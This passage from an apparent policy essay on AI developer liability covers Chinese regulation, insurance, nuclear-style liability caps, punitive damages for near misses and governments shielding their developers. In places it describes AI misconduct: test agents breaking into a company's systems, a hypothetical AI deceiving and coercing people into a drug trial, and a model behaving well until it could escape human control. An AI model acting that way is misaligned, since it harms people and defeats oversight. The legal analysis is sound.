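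Procurators, who are state prosecutors, and consumer associations can also sue in the public interest. Dai and colleagues describe a case in which procurators in Xi'an sued a seller of substandard protein powder and won punitive damages of about 4.5 million yuan. A similar suit against an AI developer could cost it far more than any private claim so far, but procurators or a consumer association would have to decide to bring it.

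### Regulators and private suits

Regulation probably accounts for most of a Chinese developer's safety spending. A developer must pass a security assessment and file its service with the internet regulator before it can offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing public opinion. For the assessment, technical guidance from 2024 calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers to be acceptable.

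Suppose a new chatbot would earn 1 million yuan a day and a failed assessment would delay its launch by 60 days. The delay would cost the developer 60 million yuan, as much as 6,000 awards the size of the one in the Ultraman case. The developer would spend heavily to avoid that delay even if nobody ever sued.

Private suits mostly reinforce the same rules. The Hangzhou developer won partly because it had completed its filing and assessment, as the *Workers' Daily* commentary in *Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) emphasises. Ivy Liang therefore advises providers to keep records of incidents, warnings and complaints for use in court. A developer that has already paid for compliance has much of what it needs to defend itself against negligence claims, so the suits give it little reason to do more.

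But the regulators' assessment concentrates on what a model says, including political content, discrimination and false information, rather than on the harm agents could do to the public. A developer could pass it with an agent that answers every question acceptably but misuses a customer's passwords. Liability could in principle fill this gap, because the fault rule covers any kind of harm, but so far awards look too small and proof too difficult.

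### The Hugging Face intrusion under Chinese law

If a Chinese developer's test agents broke into a company in Shanghai as OpenAI's did, a product liability claim would fail because the developer had not put the model into circulation. The Interim Measures drive most safety spending on chatbots, but they would not apply either, because they exclude developers that don't offer their services to the public.

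The Shanghai company could still sue under the fault rule, which requires only carelessness. Unlike LASST in California, it would not have to prove that the developer knew what its agents were doing. Under the Opinions, judges should consider an AI system's autonomy, its potential risks and the precautions that were technically possible, and a decision to restart the tests after an outage would count against the developer on all three. But the developer could cite another passage, under which courts should encourage exploration and tolerate failure.

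The loss would again be mostly financial, so the company would have to show that the developer had broken a duty of care. If the company had lost $2 million and had a 50% chance of winning, the developer's expected liability would be $1 million, as in the French example. If the court accepted only half of the company's staff costs and other expenses, the expected liability would fall to $500,000. The company would also need the developer's internal records. Unless the developer published them, as OpenAI did, the company would have to persuade a judge to order their disclosure without knowing exactly what they contained.

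## Harms too large to pay for, and the role of insurance

A judgment-proof company can't pay all the damages a court could award, and the damages it can't pay don't deter it. Suppose the developer in the first illustration, whose agent could cause $2 billion of harm, has only $200 million. Its total expected cost is $8 million without the $10 million of safety spending and $12 million with it, the same as if courts made it pay for only a tenth of the harm, so it doesn't spend the $10 million.

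Making cases easier to win doesn't solve this, because the developer can't pay the full damages. It would need at least $250 million in assets before a negligence rule made the $10 million worth spending, and about $333 million under strict liability. It also has no financial reason to build a shutdown system that would cut the harm from $2 billion to $500 million. The system would prevent $60 million of expected harm, but the developer would lose its $200 million either way. Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that can't pay for all the harm it causes also does too much of the risky activity. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms on grounds of fairness, which can further reduce the most a developer would have to pay.

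### What a leading developer could pay

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026 because it plans to sell shares to the public. On 30 September it had $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and an unused credit line of $14.8 billion, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic现金及短期投资合计1319亿美元 前三季度经营现金流转正* (2026). *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only companies, excluding banks, that had more cash at the end of June. A $2 billion award would take about 1.5% of Anthropic's cash and investments. The $200 million example therefore fits small developers, and start-ups that deploy agents, much better than it fits Anthropic.

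Even Anthropic would be judgment-proof in a catastrophe, meaning it could not pay the damages in full. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, imagines an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, close to the value US regulators use, the harm is $10 trillion, and Anthropic's cash and investments would cover 1.3% of it. A precaution that lowered the probability of this disaster by a tenth of a percentage point would prevent $10 billion of expected harm but save Anthropic only about $132 million in expected damages. If the precaution cost $1 billion, liability would not lead Anthropic to take it, though other motives might. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects.

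Revenue overstates what a developer can pay in damages because most of it goes to costs. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of nearly $7 billion in one quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

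Market value is also a misleading measure of what a company could pay in damages. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), but that price reflects profits they expect over many years. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, customers might leave and governments might ban its products, so much of the value could disappear before any court awarded damages. Victims may still receive shares in the reorganised company after a bankruptcy. The fear of losing that value gives the owners a reason to take care, but damages add little to that fear if the disaster would ruin the company anyway.

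Victims would also have to compete with other creditors. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all on computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Williams warns that the company could struggle to meet these commitments if its growth slows. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $100 billion left, owing $200 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for broken contracts. If all creditors rank equally, the victims receive $40 billion, or 20 cents on the dollar. Lenders with a claim on particular assets, such as data centres, would be paid from those assets first, leaving less for victims.

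### How companies behave when they have less to lose

A wealthy company can make itself partly judgment-proof by putting a dangerous activity in a subsidiary, because the parent normally risks only what it has invested there. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied a 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, that made it harder to make parent companies pay to clean up their subsidiaries' pollution. The ruling changed little in regions where federal appeals courts already protected parents in this way. In the regions where parents gained protection, subsidiaries' plants increased their toxic emissions by 5% to 9% relative to plants in the other regions. The plants didn't seem to be producing more, but the companies had invested less in reducing pollution.

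This is fairly strong evidence, because the companies didn't choose the ruling and the comparison plants faced the same national economy. The effect is modest, but pollution is also subject to permits and inspections, which still applied after the ruling. An AI developer that moved its riskiest agents into a thinly funded subsidiary would face fewer such checks. However, a parent that trains the model itself could still be liable for its own carelessness.

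Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, tested whether companies avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to small firms. They compared industries with different levels of worker exposure to cancer-causing substances, which can lead to lawsuits decades later. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries may have attracted small firms for other reasons, such as weaker unions, and the study didn't measure whether more people fell ill. Still, the finding suggests that raising liability for large AI developers could push risky uses of agents towards companies with few assets to lose in a lawsuit.

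### How insurance can restore the incentive, or weaken it

If the law makes the $200 million developer buy $2 billion of insurance, an insurer will pay for the accident and will want to charge for the risk. The result depends on whether the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. The figures below leave out the insurer's costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Developer's total cost if it spends nothing on safety | Total cost if it spends $10 million |
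|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $8 million | $12 million |
| Full cover, with a premium that reflects the risk | $80 million | $30 million |
| Full cover, with a flat premium of $80 million | $80 million | $90 million |

When the premium reflects the risk, the developer spends the $10 million to save $60 million in premiums. But it won't buy this policy voluntarily, because going without insurance costs it only $8 million, and this is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

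With a flat premium, a developer that spends money on safety gets nothing back, which can make matters worse than having no insurance. A developer with $2 billion of its own would have spent the $10 million if uninsured, but has no reason to once a flat-rate insurer covers the whole loss. Insurers usually respond by making customers pay the first part of any loss. That works less well here, because the developer would have to bear at least a sixth of the harm to have a reason to spend the money, and the companies that most need insurance can't afford that share.

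Insurers can also set conditions for coverage and send inspectors. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, built its business on inspecting the boilers it covered. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers often control risk better than government regulators because they lose money when they judge it badly. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) are much more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*. They argue that an insurer that pays to develop better safety rules can't stop its competitors from copying them, and that it can protect its profits more cheaply by raising prices or refusing to cover a risk.

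The best evidence that insurers can reduce harm comes from petrol stations. US law requires owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds to cover these costs, which charged owners of safe and unsafe tanks much the same. Michigan's fund ran short of money in the mid-1990s, and owners had to turn to private insurers, whose premiums depended on features such as a tank's age and its leak detection. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared Michigan with nearby states that kept their funds, and estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

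Fuel tank risks are easier to price than AI risks, however, because tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which ones are dangerous, and an old steel tank doesn't change after an inspection. AI developers replace their models every few months, and the worst possible accidents have never happened. Risk-based premiums should therefore work better for common failures, such as agents that make wrong payments, than for catastrophes. A legislature would also have to decide how much insurance to require, and Weil notes that regulators would need to estimate the most harm a system could do.

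### The nuclear model

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents, and companies wouldn't build reactors without cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress extended in 2024 until the end of 2065, now works in layers:

1. The operator of a large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site, the limit since January 2024.
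2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge, in yearly instalments. For some 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion.
3. Beyond that, the industry owes nothing. The Act says that Congress will consider what else to do for the victims.

The shared layer gives nuclear operators a reason to watch one another, because each would pay for another's accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded an institute that inspects and rates plants. But the operator that causes an accident owes the same contribution per reactor as the others, so this layer doesn't reward an operator for making its own plant safer. The fear of losing the reactor is probably a stronger incentive for its owner.

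The limit is low compared with the cost of the worst accidents. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster at more than 13 trillion yen, then about $120 billion. Critics therefore call the cap a subsidy, but estimates of its size vary widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, valued it at about $22 million per reactor a year. The Congressional Budget Office (2008), in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity*, put it at about $600,000. The value depends on the probability of a very severe accident, which nobody can measure well. A liability cap for AI would be hard to value for the same reason.

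Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, accept that capping liability doesn't reduce the danger itself, but think the prospect of a cap could persuade AI developers to let a federal body certify their safety practices. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of risk management can make insurance easier to get. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but have no comparable rules for advanced AI.

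The shared layer would also be harder to copy for AI. There are only a few leading AI developers, so each would have to contribute billions of dollars to match the nuclear pool. They compete much more directly than electricity companies do, so they have less reason to tell one another about their safety problems.

### Insurance for AI in 2026

Insurance falls far short of covering a catastrophe. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover one, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Existing cover is small even for ordinary lawsuits. In the autumn of 2025, Semafor put OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks at up to $300 million, though this figure is disputed. Even $300 million would cover only 15% of the harm in the $2 billion example. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion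 copyright settlement with authors, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

Many older business policies don't mention AI, so it is open to dispute whether they cover it. Insurers have begun to settle the question by excluding AI. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI from a company's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. By November, exclusions were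 spreading in both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

Insurers still have no standard approach to AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a report that found the market split and predicted disputes over policies that don't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes over the new exclusions as well. Suppose an agent built on a language model turns off a building's ventilation and poisons a tenant. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the building's owner could argue that the exclusion is about generated content and that a stopped fan caused the injury. American courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer.

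Exclusions leave a deployer with assets more exposed, which gives it more reason to restrict its agents and look for a safer model. A small deployer becomes judgment-proof, and its victims will turn to the developer. Customers may also ask the developer to promise to cover their losses. Sellers reports that Anthropic has made some uncapped promises of this kind, which puts more of the cost on the company that can retrain the model.

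A few companies sell specialist cover for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla assesses a model before insuring it. In an example from the Financial Times, its policy could pay out if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% when tested to 85% later. A developer has to show test results to get this kind of cover. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with outside audits and testing against its own safety standard.

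These requirements could reward safety spending, but they mostly apply to businesses that deploy AI, and the insurers have seen few claims from which to learn which tests predict accidents. Ordinary computer security checks may not be enough. Erin Kenneally says that standard cyber controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*), though her company sells evidence about AI risks to insurers and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Insurers had similar trouble with cyberattacks in the 2010s. After huge losses, they raised premiums, narrowed their cover and used more data, according to Semafor.

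In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes government measures to build a larger AI insurance market, which he thinks would speed up the use of AI. Some delay may be useful for safety, because an insurer that refuses to cover an agent at any reasonable price warns its customer. Proposals for stricter liability don't always address insurance. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for harms too large for any insurer to cover, but its summary lists no duty to buy insurance.

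### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil suggests charging developers for catastrophes before they happen. His example is an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. The victims' losses are small enough to compensate, but the case shows that the system will deceive and coerce people, and a more capable one might do so on a far larger scale. Weil would hold the developer strictly liable and have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took.

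The size of the award depends on how many such "warning shots" occur for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would do uninsurable harm H and there are n warning shots for each one, the punitive damages in each case should be

H / n

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If there are 1,000 warning shots for each catastrophe, one will occur every ten years on average. An award of $10 billion for each warning shot would then cost the developer an expected $1 billion a year, equal to the expected harm. But if the developer and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion at once, this method fails when warning shots are rare, because each award would have to exceed that limit.

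| Warning shots per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each case | Share of the catastrophic harm that the developer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 100% |
| 100 | $100 billion | 20% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 2% |

American law would not currently allow such awards. If the people in the drug trial lost $5 million, the Supreme Court's usual limit of nine times the loss would permit about $45 million, less than half a percent of the $10 billion. In 1993 the Court did uphold an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in 2007 it ruled that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, a group that includes nearly everyone at risk from a catastrophe. Juries can still consider the danger to others when judging how bad the conduct was.

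State law adds obstacles. Most states allow punitive damages only for malice or conscious disregard, which a careful developer won't have shown. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation or $500,000, whichever is greater. California and New York don't let insurers pay punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay the $10 billion itself. A legislature could change these rules, but not the constitutional limits.

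Courts would also need to estimate n. If the true value is 100 and the court assumes 1,000, the developer pays a tenth of what it should. Weil acknowledges that researchers still have to develop ways of measuring these risks. Experts who disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all would give a jury very different figures, and a developer would find it hard to plan its safety spending around the result.

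The proposal could also lead developers to save money by training out small deceptions, since they would owe punitive damages for visible failures, without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil himself points out that a model more aware of its situation might behave well until it could escape human control. Developers would also have a strong motive to keep near misses secret or to settle early. A developer facing a $10 billion award might offer the drug trial's victims $500 million for losses of $5 million, and nobody else would learn what the system had done.

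The Hugging Face intrusion looks like the kind of warning Weil means. The loss was small, the agents did something their developer hadn't wanted, and a more dangerous model might have attacked a hospital or a power grid. But courts can award punitive damages only if a claim succeeds, and a negligence claim would probably fail under American law because the loss was purely financial. Lawmakers would have to let victims of such intrusions sue before courts could award punitive damages. If such warnings turn out to be rare, Weil accepts that regulators may have to approve advanced models before release, as the FDA approves drugs.

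## How states protect their own AI developers

A national champion is a company that a government favours because it sees the company's success as a national interest. Leading AI developers fit this description because they bring their home country profits, taxes, skilled jobs and military advantages, but their models can hurt people anywhere. A government that counts only domestic benefits and harms may therefore want weaker liability than would be best for the world.

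Suppose the developer in the first illustration and all its shareholders are in one country, but only a tenth of the $2 billion harm would occur there.

| Safety spending | Expected harm at home | Expected harm abroad | Total cost to the home country | Total cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $8 million | $72 million | $8 million | $80 million |
| $10 million | $2 million | $18 million | $12 million | $30 million |
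| $25 million | $1 million | $9 million | $26 million | $35 million |

The world does best if the developer spends $10 million on safety, but the home country does best if the developer spends nothing. The home country then saves a net $4 million, while people abroad bear another $54 million of expected harm. The home government would want the developer to spend the $10 million only if more than a sixth of the harm fell at home.

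A country with many AI users and no leading developer may instead want liability stricter than would be best for the world, because its people suffer the harm while foreign shareholders pay for the precautions. But few governments consider only this, since they also answer to injured voters, want foreigners to trust their exports and may fear retaliation.

### The available tools

The most direct tool is immunity. A 2005 US law, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the act barred Mexico's suit over weapons reaching drug cartels. As in the illustration, the victims were outside the manufacturers' home country, although domestic gun politics explain the law better than exports do. Caps on liability, like the one for nuclear operators, and time limits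 on suits, like the one in the 1994 aviation statute, give partial immunity.

A state can also replace lawsuits with a compensation fund. West Germany did this after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects. The manufacturer, Grünenthal, paid 100 million marks into the fund, the government added a similar sum, and a law that took effect in 1972 ended the victims' claims against the company. Victims received money without proving fault, but taxpayers have paid most of the later costs.

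Governments can also protect their developers in less visible ways. In the United States, federal law can preempt (override) state law, which can remove claims without any lawmaker having to defend immunity. Officials can pressure victims and their lawyers to drop a case. A government can also postpone a rule it has already accepted, or leave disputes to courts that favour local companies.

### Do courts favour local companies?

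Some American states elect their judges, and out-of-state companies can't vote in those elections. *Court Politics* (Tabarrok and Helland, 1999) compared tort awards across states and found that awards against out-of-state businesses were about 40% higher in states with partisan judicial elections than in states with nonpartisan ones. The gap largely disappeared in federal courts, where judges serve for life and apply the same state law in many of these disputes, so differences in the laws themselves are unlikely to explain it.

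Most leading American developers are based in California, so courts in other states have little reason to protect them and may even treat them more harshly. This helps explain why developers seek federal protection. California doesn't entirely fit the pattern of states protecting their own developers, because it passed section 1714.46, which stops its companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

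*Xenophilia in American Courts* (Clermont and Eisenberg, 1996) found that foreigners won a larger share of their civil cases in US federal courts than Americans did. It suggests that foreigners fear American courts and settle all but their strongest cases. Win rates alone therefore can't show whether a court is fair.

The same difficulty affects research on China. *Patent Litigation in China* (Bian, 2018) found that foreign patent owners did at least as well as Chinese ones, but they may have chosen their cases more carefully. Better evidence comes from a reform that took control over local courts' budgets and appointments away from local governments. *Judicial Independence, Local Protectionism, and Economic Integration* (Liu et al., 2022) compared courts that adopted the reform at different times and found that local defendants won less often against outsiders after the change. The bias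 it measured favours companies from the same area over other Chinese companies. This could matter for AI because Chinese cities compete to attract developers.

### Diesel cars and baby milk

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cut emissions only during official tests. Under a 2016 settlement covering about 475,000 cars, American owners could sell their car back at its value before the scandal or have it modified. They also received about $5,100 to $10,000 in cash. In Germany, where about 2.4 million cars had the software, the company at first offered a repair and no money. In 2020 it agreed to pay about €830 million to about 260,000 owners who had joined a collective claim. These owners kept their cars and received between €1,350 and €6,257 each.

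The gap between what American and German Volkswagen owners received owes more to German procedure than to German judges, although favouritism is a natural suspicion because the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the company's voting shares. American limits on these emissions were stricter, which made the cars harder to repair, and American owners could bring a class action from the start. Germany created its collective claim only in November 2018, weeks before many owners' claims would have expired. Its highest civil court ruled against Volkswagen in May 2020, which let other owners return their cars for the purchase price minus a deduction for use. A government can still protect a company by leaving procedure weak.

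The United States may also have been harsher on Volkswagen because it was a foreign company. Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, while General Motors had paid $900 million over a faulty ignition switch linked to 124 deaths. Volkswagen's deception was more deliberate, so the comparison is only suggestive.

China used several of the tools together in its response to the melamine scandal of 2008. Dairy suppliers had added melamine, an industrial chemical, to milk so that it would pass protein tests. Six babies died and about 300,000 became ill. The government arranged a scheme in which 22 dairy companies paid 1.1 billion yuan. Families received 200,000 yuan for a death, 30,000 for a serious illness and 2,000 for a milder one. Courts at first refused to accept lawsuits, and lawyers reported that officials had urged them to withdraw from the cases. Zhao Lianhai, a father who had organised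 other parents, received a prison sentence of two and a half years.

The state was severe in other ways. Courts sentenced two men to death and the head of Sanlu, the dairy company at the centre of the scandal, to life in prison. Sanlu went bankrupt. A Chinese AI developer might likewise face ruin after a national scandal but pay little for smaller accidents. The threat of ruin gives it a reason to prevent a scandal or to hide one.

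### American preemption and tort claims

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing tort claims against AI developers. The Trump administration had tried for a year to displace state AI laws, which might, for example, require safety reports from developers. Those laws are separate from negligence law, which applies to everyone.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order doesn't mention tort claims or displace them. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge to block it. The task force could challenge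 a statute that helps plaintiffs, such as section 1714.46, but ordinary negligence law would remain.

The administration failed twice in 2025 to get preemption of state AI laws into legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. In March 2026 the White House tried again with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations to Congress. Under its proposals, states would keep their "laws of general applicability", which should include negligence and product liability, but they could not regulate AI development or penalise developers "for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

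The recommendations do not displace any law by themselves, but that last clause could remove some tort claims if Congress enacted it. A court would have to decide whether damages count as a penalty. If they do, someone robbed by a criminal using an agent might lose the claim against its developer, much as victims of gun crime lose claims against gun makers. Weil's phishing victims could still sue, because the user in that example did nothing unlawful and the agent chose the crime on its own. Kraus (2026) adds in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* that "general applicability" is ambiguous, since it can exclude laws written specifically for AI.

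In June a group of Republican and Democratic House members released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Large developers would have to follow federal safety rules or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), published by the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, says the draft would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims. Common law, which judges develop case by case, includes most American tort law, so the draft would leave ordinary tort claims in place.

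The draft might still displace new liability laws aimed at AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to judge a state law by its practical effect rather than its label. A law that developers could obey only by changing how they train models would probably be displaced, even if it were labelled a deployment rule. The draft defines development as what a developer does before deployment, including deciding whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A state law making developers strictly liable for accidents during internal tests would therefore be at particular risk. Hugging Face could still bring its weak negligence claim, but a state might be unable to create a stronger one for AI.

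The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending in a House committee. Trahan's assurance about product liability describes the June draft, so it may not apply to the later bill.

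The U.S. House of Representatives' *Uniform Vehicle Safety Standards Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte also sponsors, would deliberately restrict tort claims by prohibiting common-law liability for failing to exceed federal vehicle safety standards. A carmaker that met the standards could then ignore a cheap improvement that Hand's formula would require. The June draft on AI does not contain a similar provision.

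Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, from March, is one of two separate Senate efforts and would add to developers' liability. It would give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft generally wouldn't preempt "a body of common law", as quoted in Mondaq's article of the same title. Ordinary tort claims would therefore survive unless they conflict with a particular provision, such as the one that would replace state claims over digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

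In the other effort, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that it would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The senators had not published any text, so it was unclear whether the bill would still allow tort claims.

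Whether the Senate bill blocks tort claims against AI developers will depend heavily on its wording. In 2008 the Supreme Court blocked a patient's tort claims over a heart catheter because Congress had displaced state "requirements" for approved devices, and the Court held that these include duties imposed by tort law. In 2002 it had allowed a claim over a boat engine, partly because that statute displaced only a state "law or regulation". If the Senate bill bars state requirements for AI safety and doesn't expressly preserve tort claims, developers will have a good argument that it blocks them. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that stricter bills would have to survive a presidential veto.

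### Delay in Europe, leniency in China

The EU has less to protect than the United States, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. The model predicts that the EU will prefer strict liability, and its new product liability rules broadly fit that prediction. But the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Until those duties apply, victims can't rely on a breach of them.

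Some of this pressure came from governments with a domestic company to promote, such as France with Mistral and Germany with Aleph Alpha. In late 2023, both countries and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models during the final negotiations on the AI Act. But a delay helps every company that sells in the EU, including much larger American ones, so it is a poor way to favour European developers. Governments can target funding more precisely. In February 2025, the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Unlike weaker liability, a subsidy of this kind supports developers without reducing their incentive to take precautions.

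The main account of China's leniency toward its AI developers is *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the law professor Angela Zhang. She argues that China's AI rules look restrictive but give the public little protection, and that they mostly signal to companies and officials that the state wants the industry to grow. The first draft of the generative AI rules, from April 2023, required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version, the Interim Measures, required only effective steps to improve accuracy. Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage but could let serious accidents happen before regulators react.

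The Hangzhou court's concern for innovation supports her account. The evidence against it includes the security assessments for chatbots, the Guangzhou and Nanjing rulings and the coming standard for driver assistance. The state has also penalized its national champions before. In 2021 it fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position.

China is strict mostly about political content, market power and physical products, and lenient mostly about compensation for private losses. Zhang's description therefore seems right about liability but too simple about regulation as a whole. It may also become outdated. Her *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese technology policy as swinging between indulgence and sudden crackdowns, which makes it hard for a developer to judge how much safety spending will be worth.

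### Would strict rules hand the lead to foreign rivals?

Liability usually depends on where the injury happens or the victim lives, not on where the developer is based. A Chinese developer that sells an agent in Texas faces Texas law, and an American one that sells in France faces French law. A strict rule therefore raises costs for every developer that sells in the market it covers. This weakens the executive order's argument, as applied to liability, that American companies must be free from "cumbersome regulation" to win a race against adversaries.

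Domestic companies can still be worse off. They are easier to sue and their assets are easier to reach. They may do their internal testing at home, where local law covers any accidents, while a foreign rival's testing accidents would happen abroad. An established company also carries liability for old products that a newcomer never sold. In the implant study, patenting fell more at American firms than at foreign ones.

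Damages are probably too small to decide a race between the largest developers. In the illustration, strict liability costs the developer $30 million, which is about 0.04% of Anthropic's operating expenses at their rate in the third quarter of 2026, about $70 billion a year. Delay is more expensive. If a four-week postponement cost Anthropic a tenth of its revenue for those four weeks, it would lose about $520 million. The argument is therefore stronger against rules that lead developers to delay releases, and it applies more to small developers than to Anthropic.

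The strict rule can make the world safer even if some customers switch to a careless foreign rival. Suppose the rival spends nothing on safety and the risk is proportional to the number of customers. Without the $10 million precaution, expected harm is $80 million. With it, expected harm is $20 million if no customers switch and $32 million if a fifth do. Counting the cost of the precaution, the rule remains worthwhile until about 83% of customers have left. The calculation leaves out the military value of having the best models. That is a legitimate concern, but a government can address it by buying or subsidising models and still let injured people sue.

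### Suing a foreign developer and collecting the money

A court can't hear a case against a foreign company unless it has jurisdiction over it. American courts usually require the company to have deliberately served the state's market. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that a New Jersey worker whose hand was badly injured by a British machine couldn't sue its manufacturer in New Jersey, because the company had sold through an American distributor without targeting the state. A developer with paying users in a state has a weaker argument against jurisdiction. But if its test agents attack a server there at random, it can argue that it never directed anything at the state.

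European and Chinese courts can more readily hear a case on the basis that the harm occurred in their territory. In the EU, victims with a product liability claim can also sue an importer or representative. They may still struggle to get evidence from China, whose Data Security Law requires companies to get official approval before giving foreign courts data stored there.

Foreign victims can sue in the developer's home country, but its courts may decline to hear the case. After gas from a plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, Indian victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in the United States. A New York judge ruled in 1986 that India was the more suitable place to hear the case. The company settled in India in 1989 for $470 million.

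A judgment is worth little if the developer has no assets where the court sits. The victim then has to ask a court in another country to enforce it:

- **In the United States**, state law governs, and most states enforce foreign awards from fair proceedings. In 2009 a federal court in California enforced a Chinese judgment of about $6.5 million against an American helicopter manufacturer over a crash in China.
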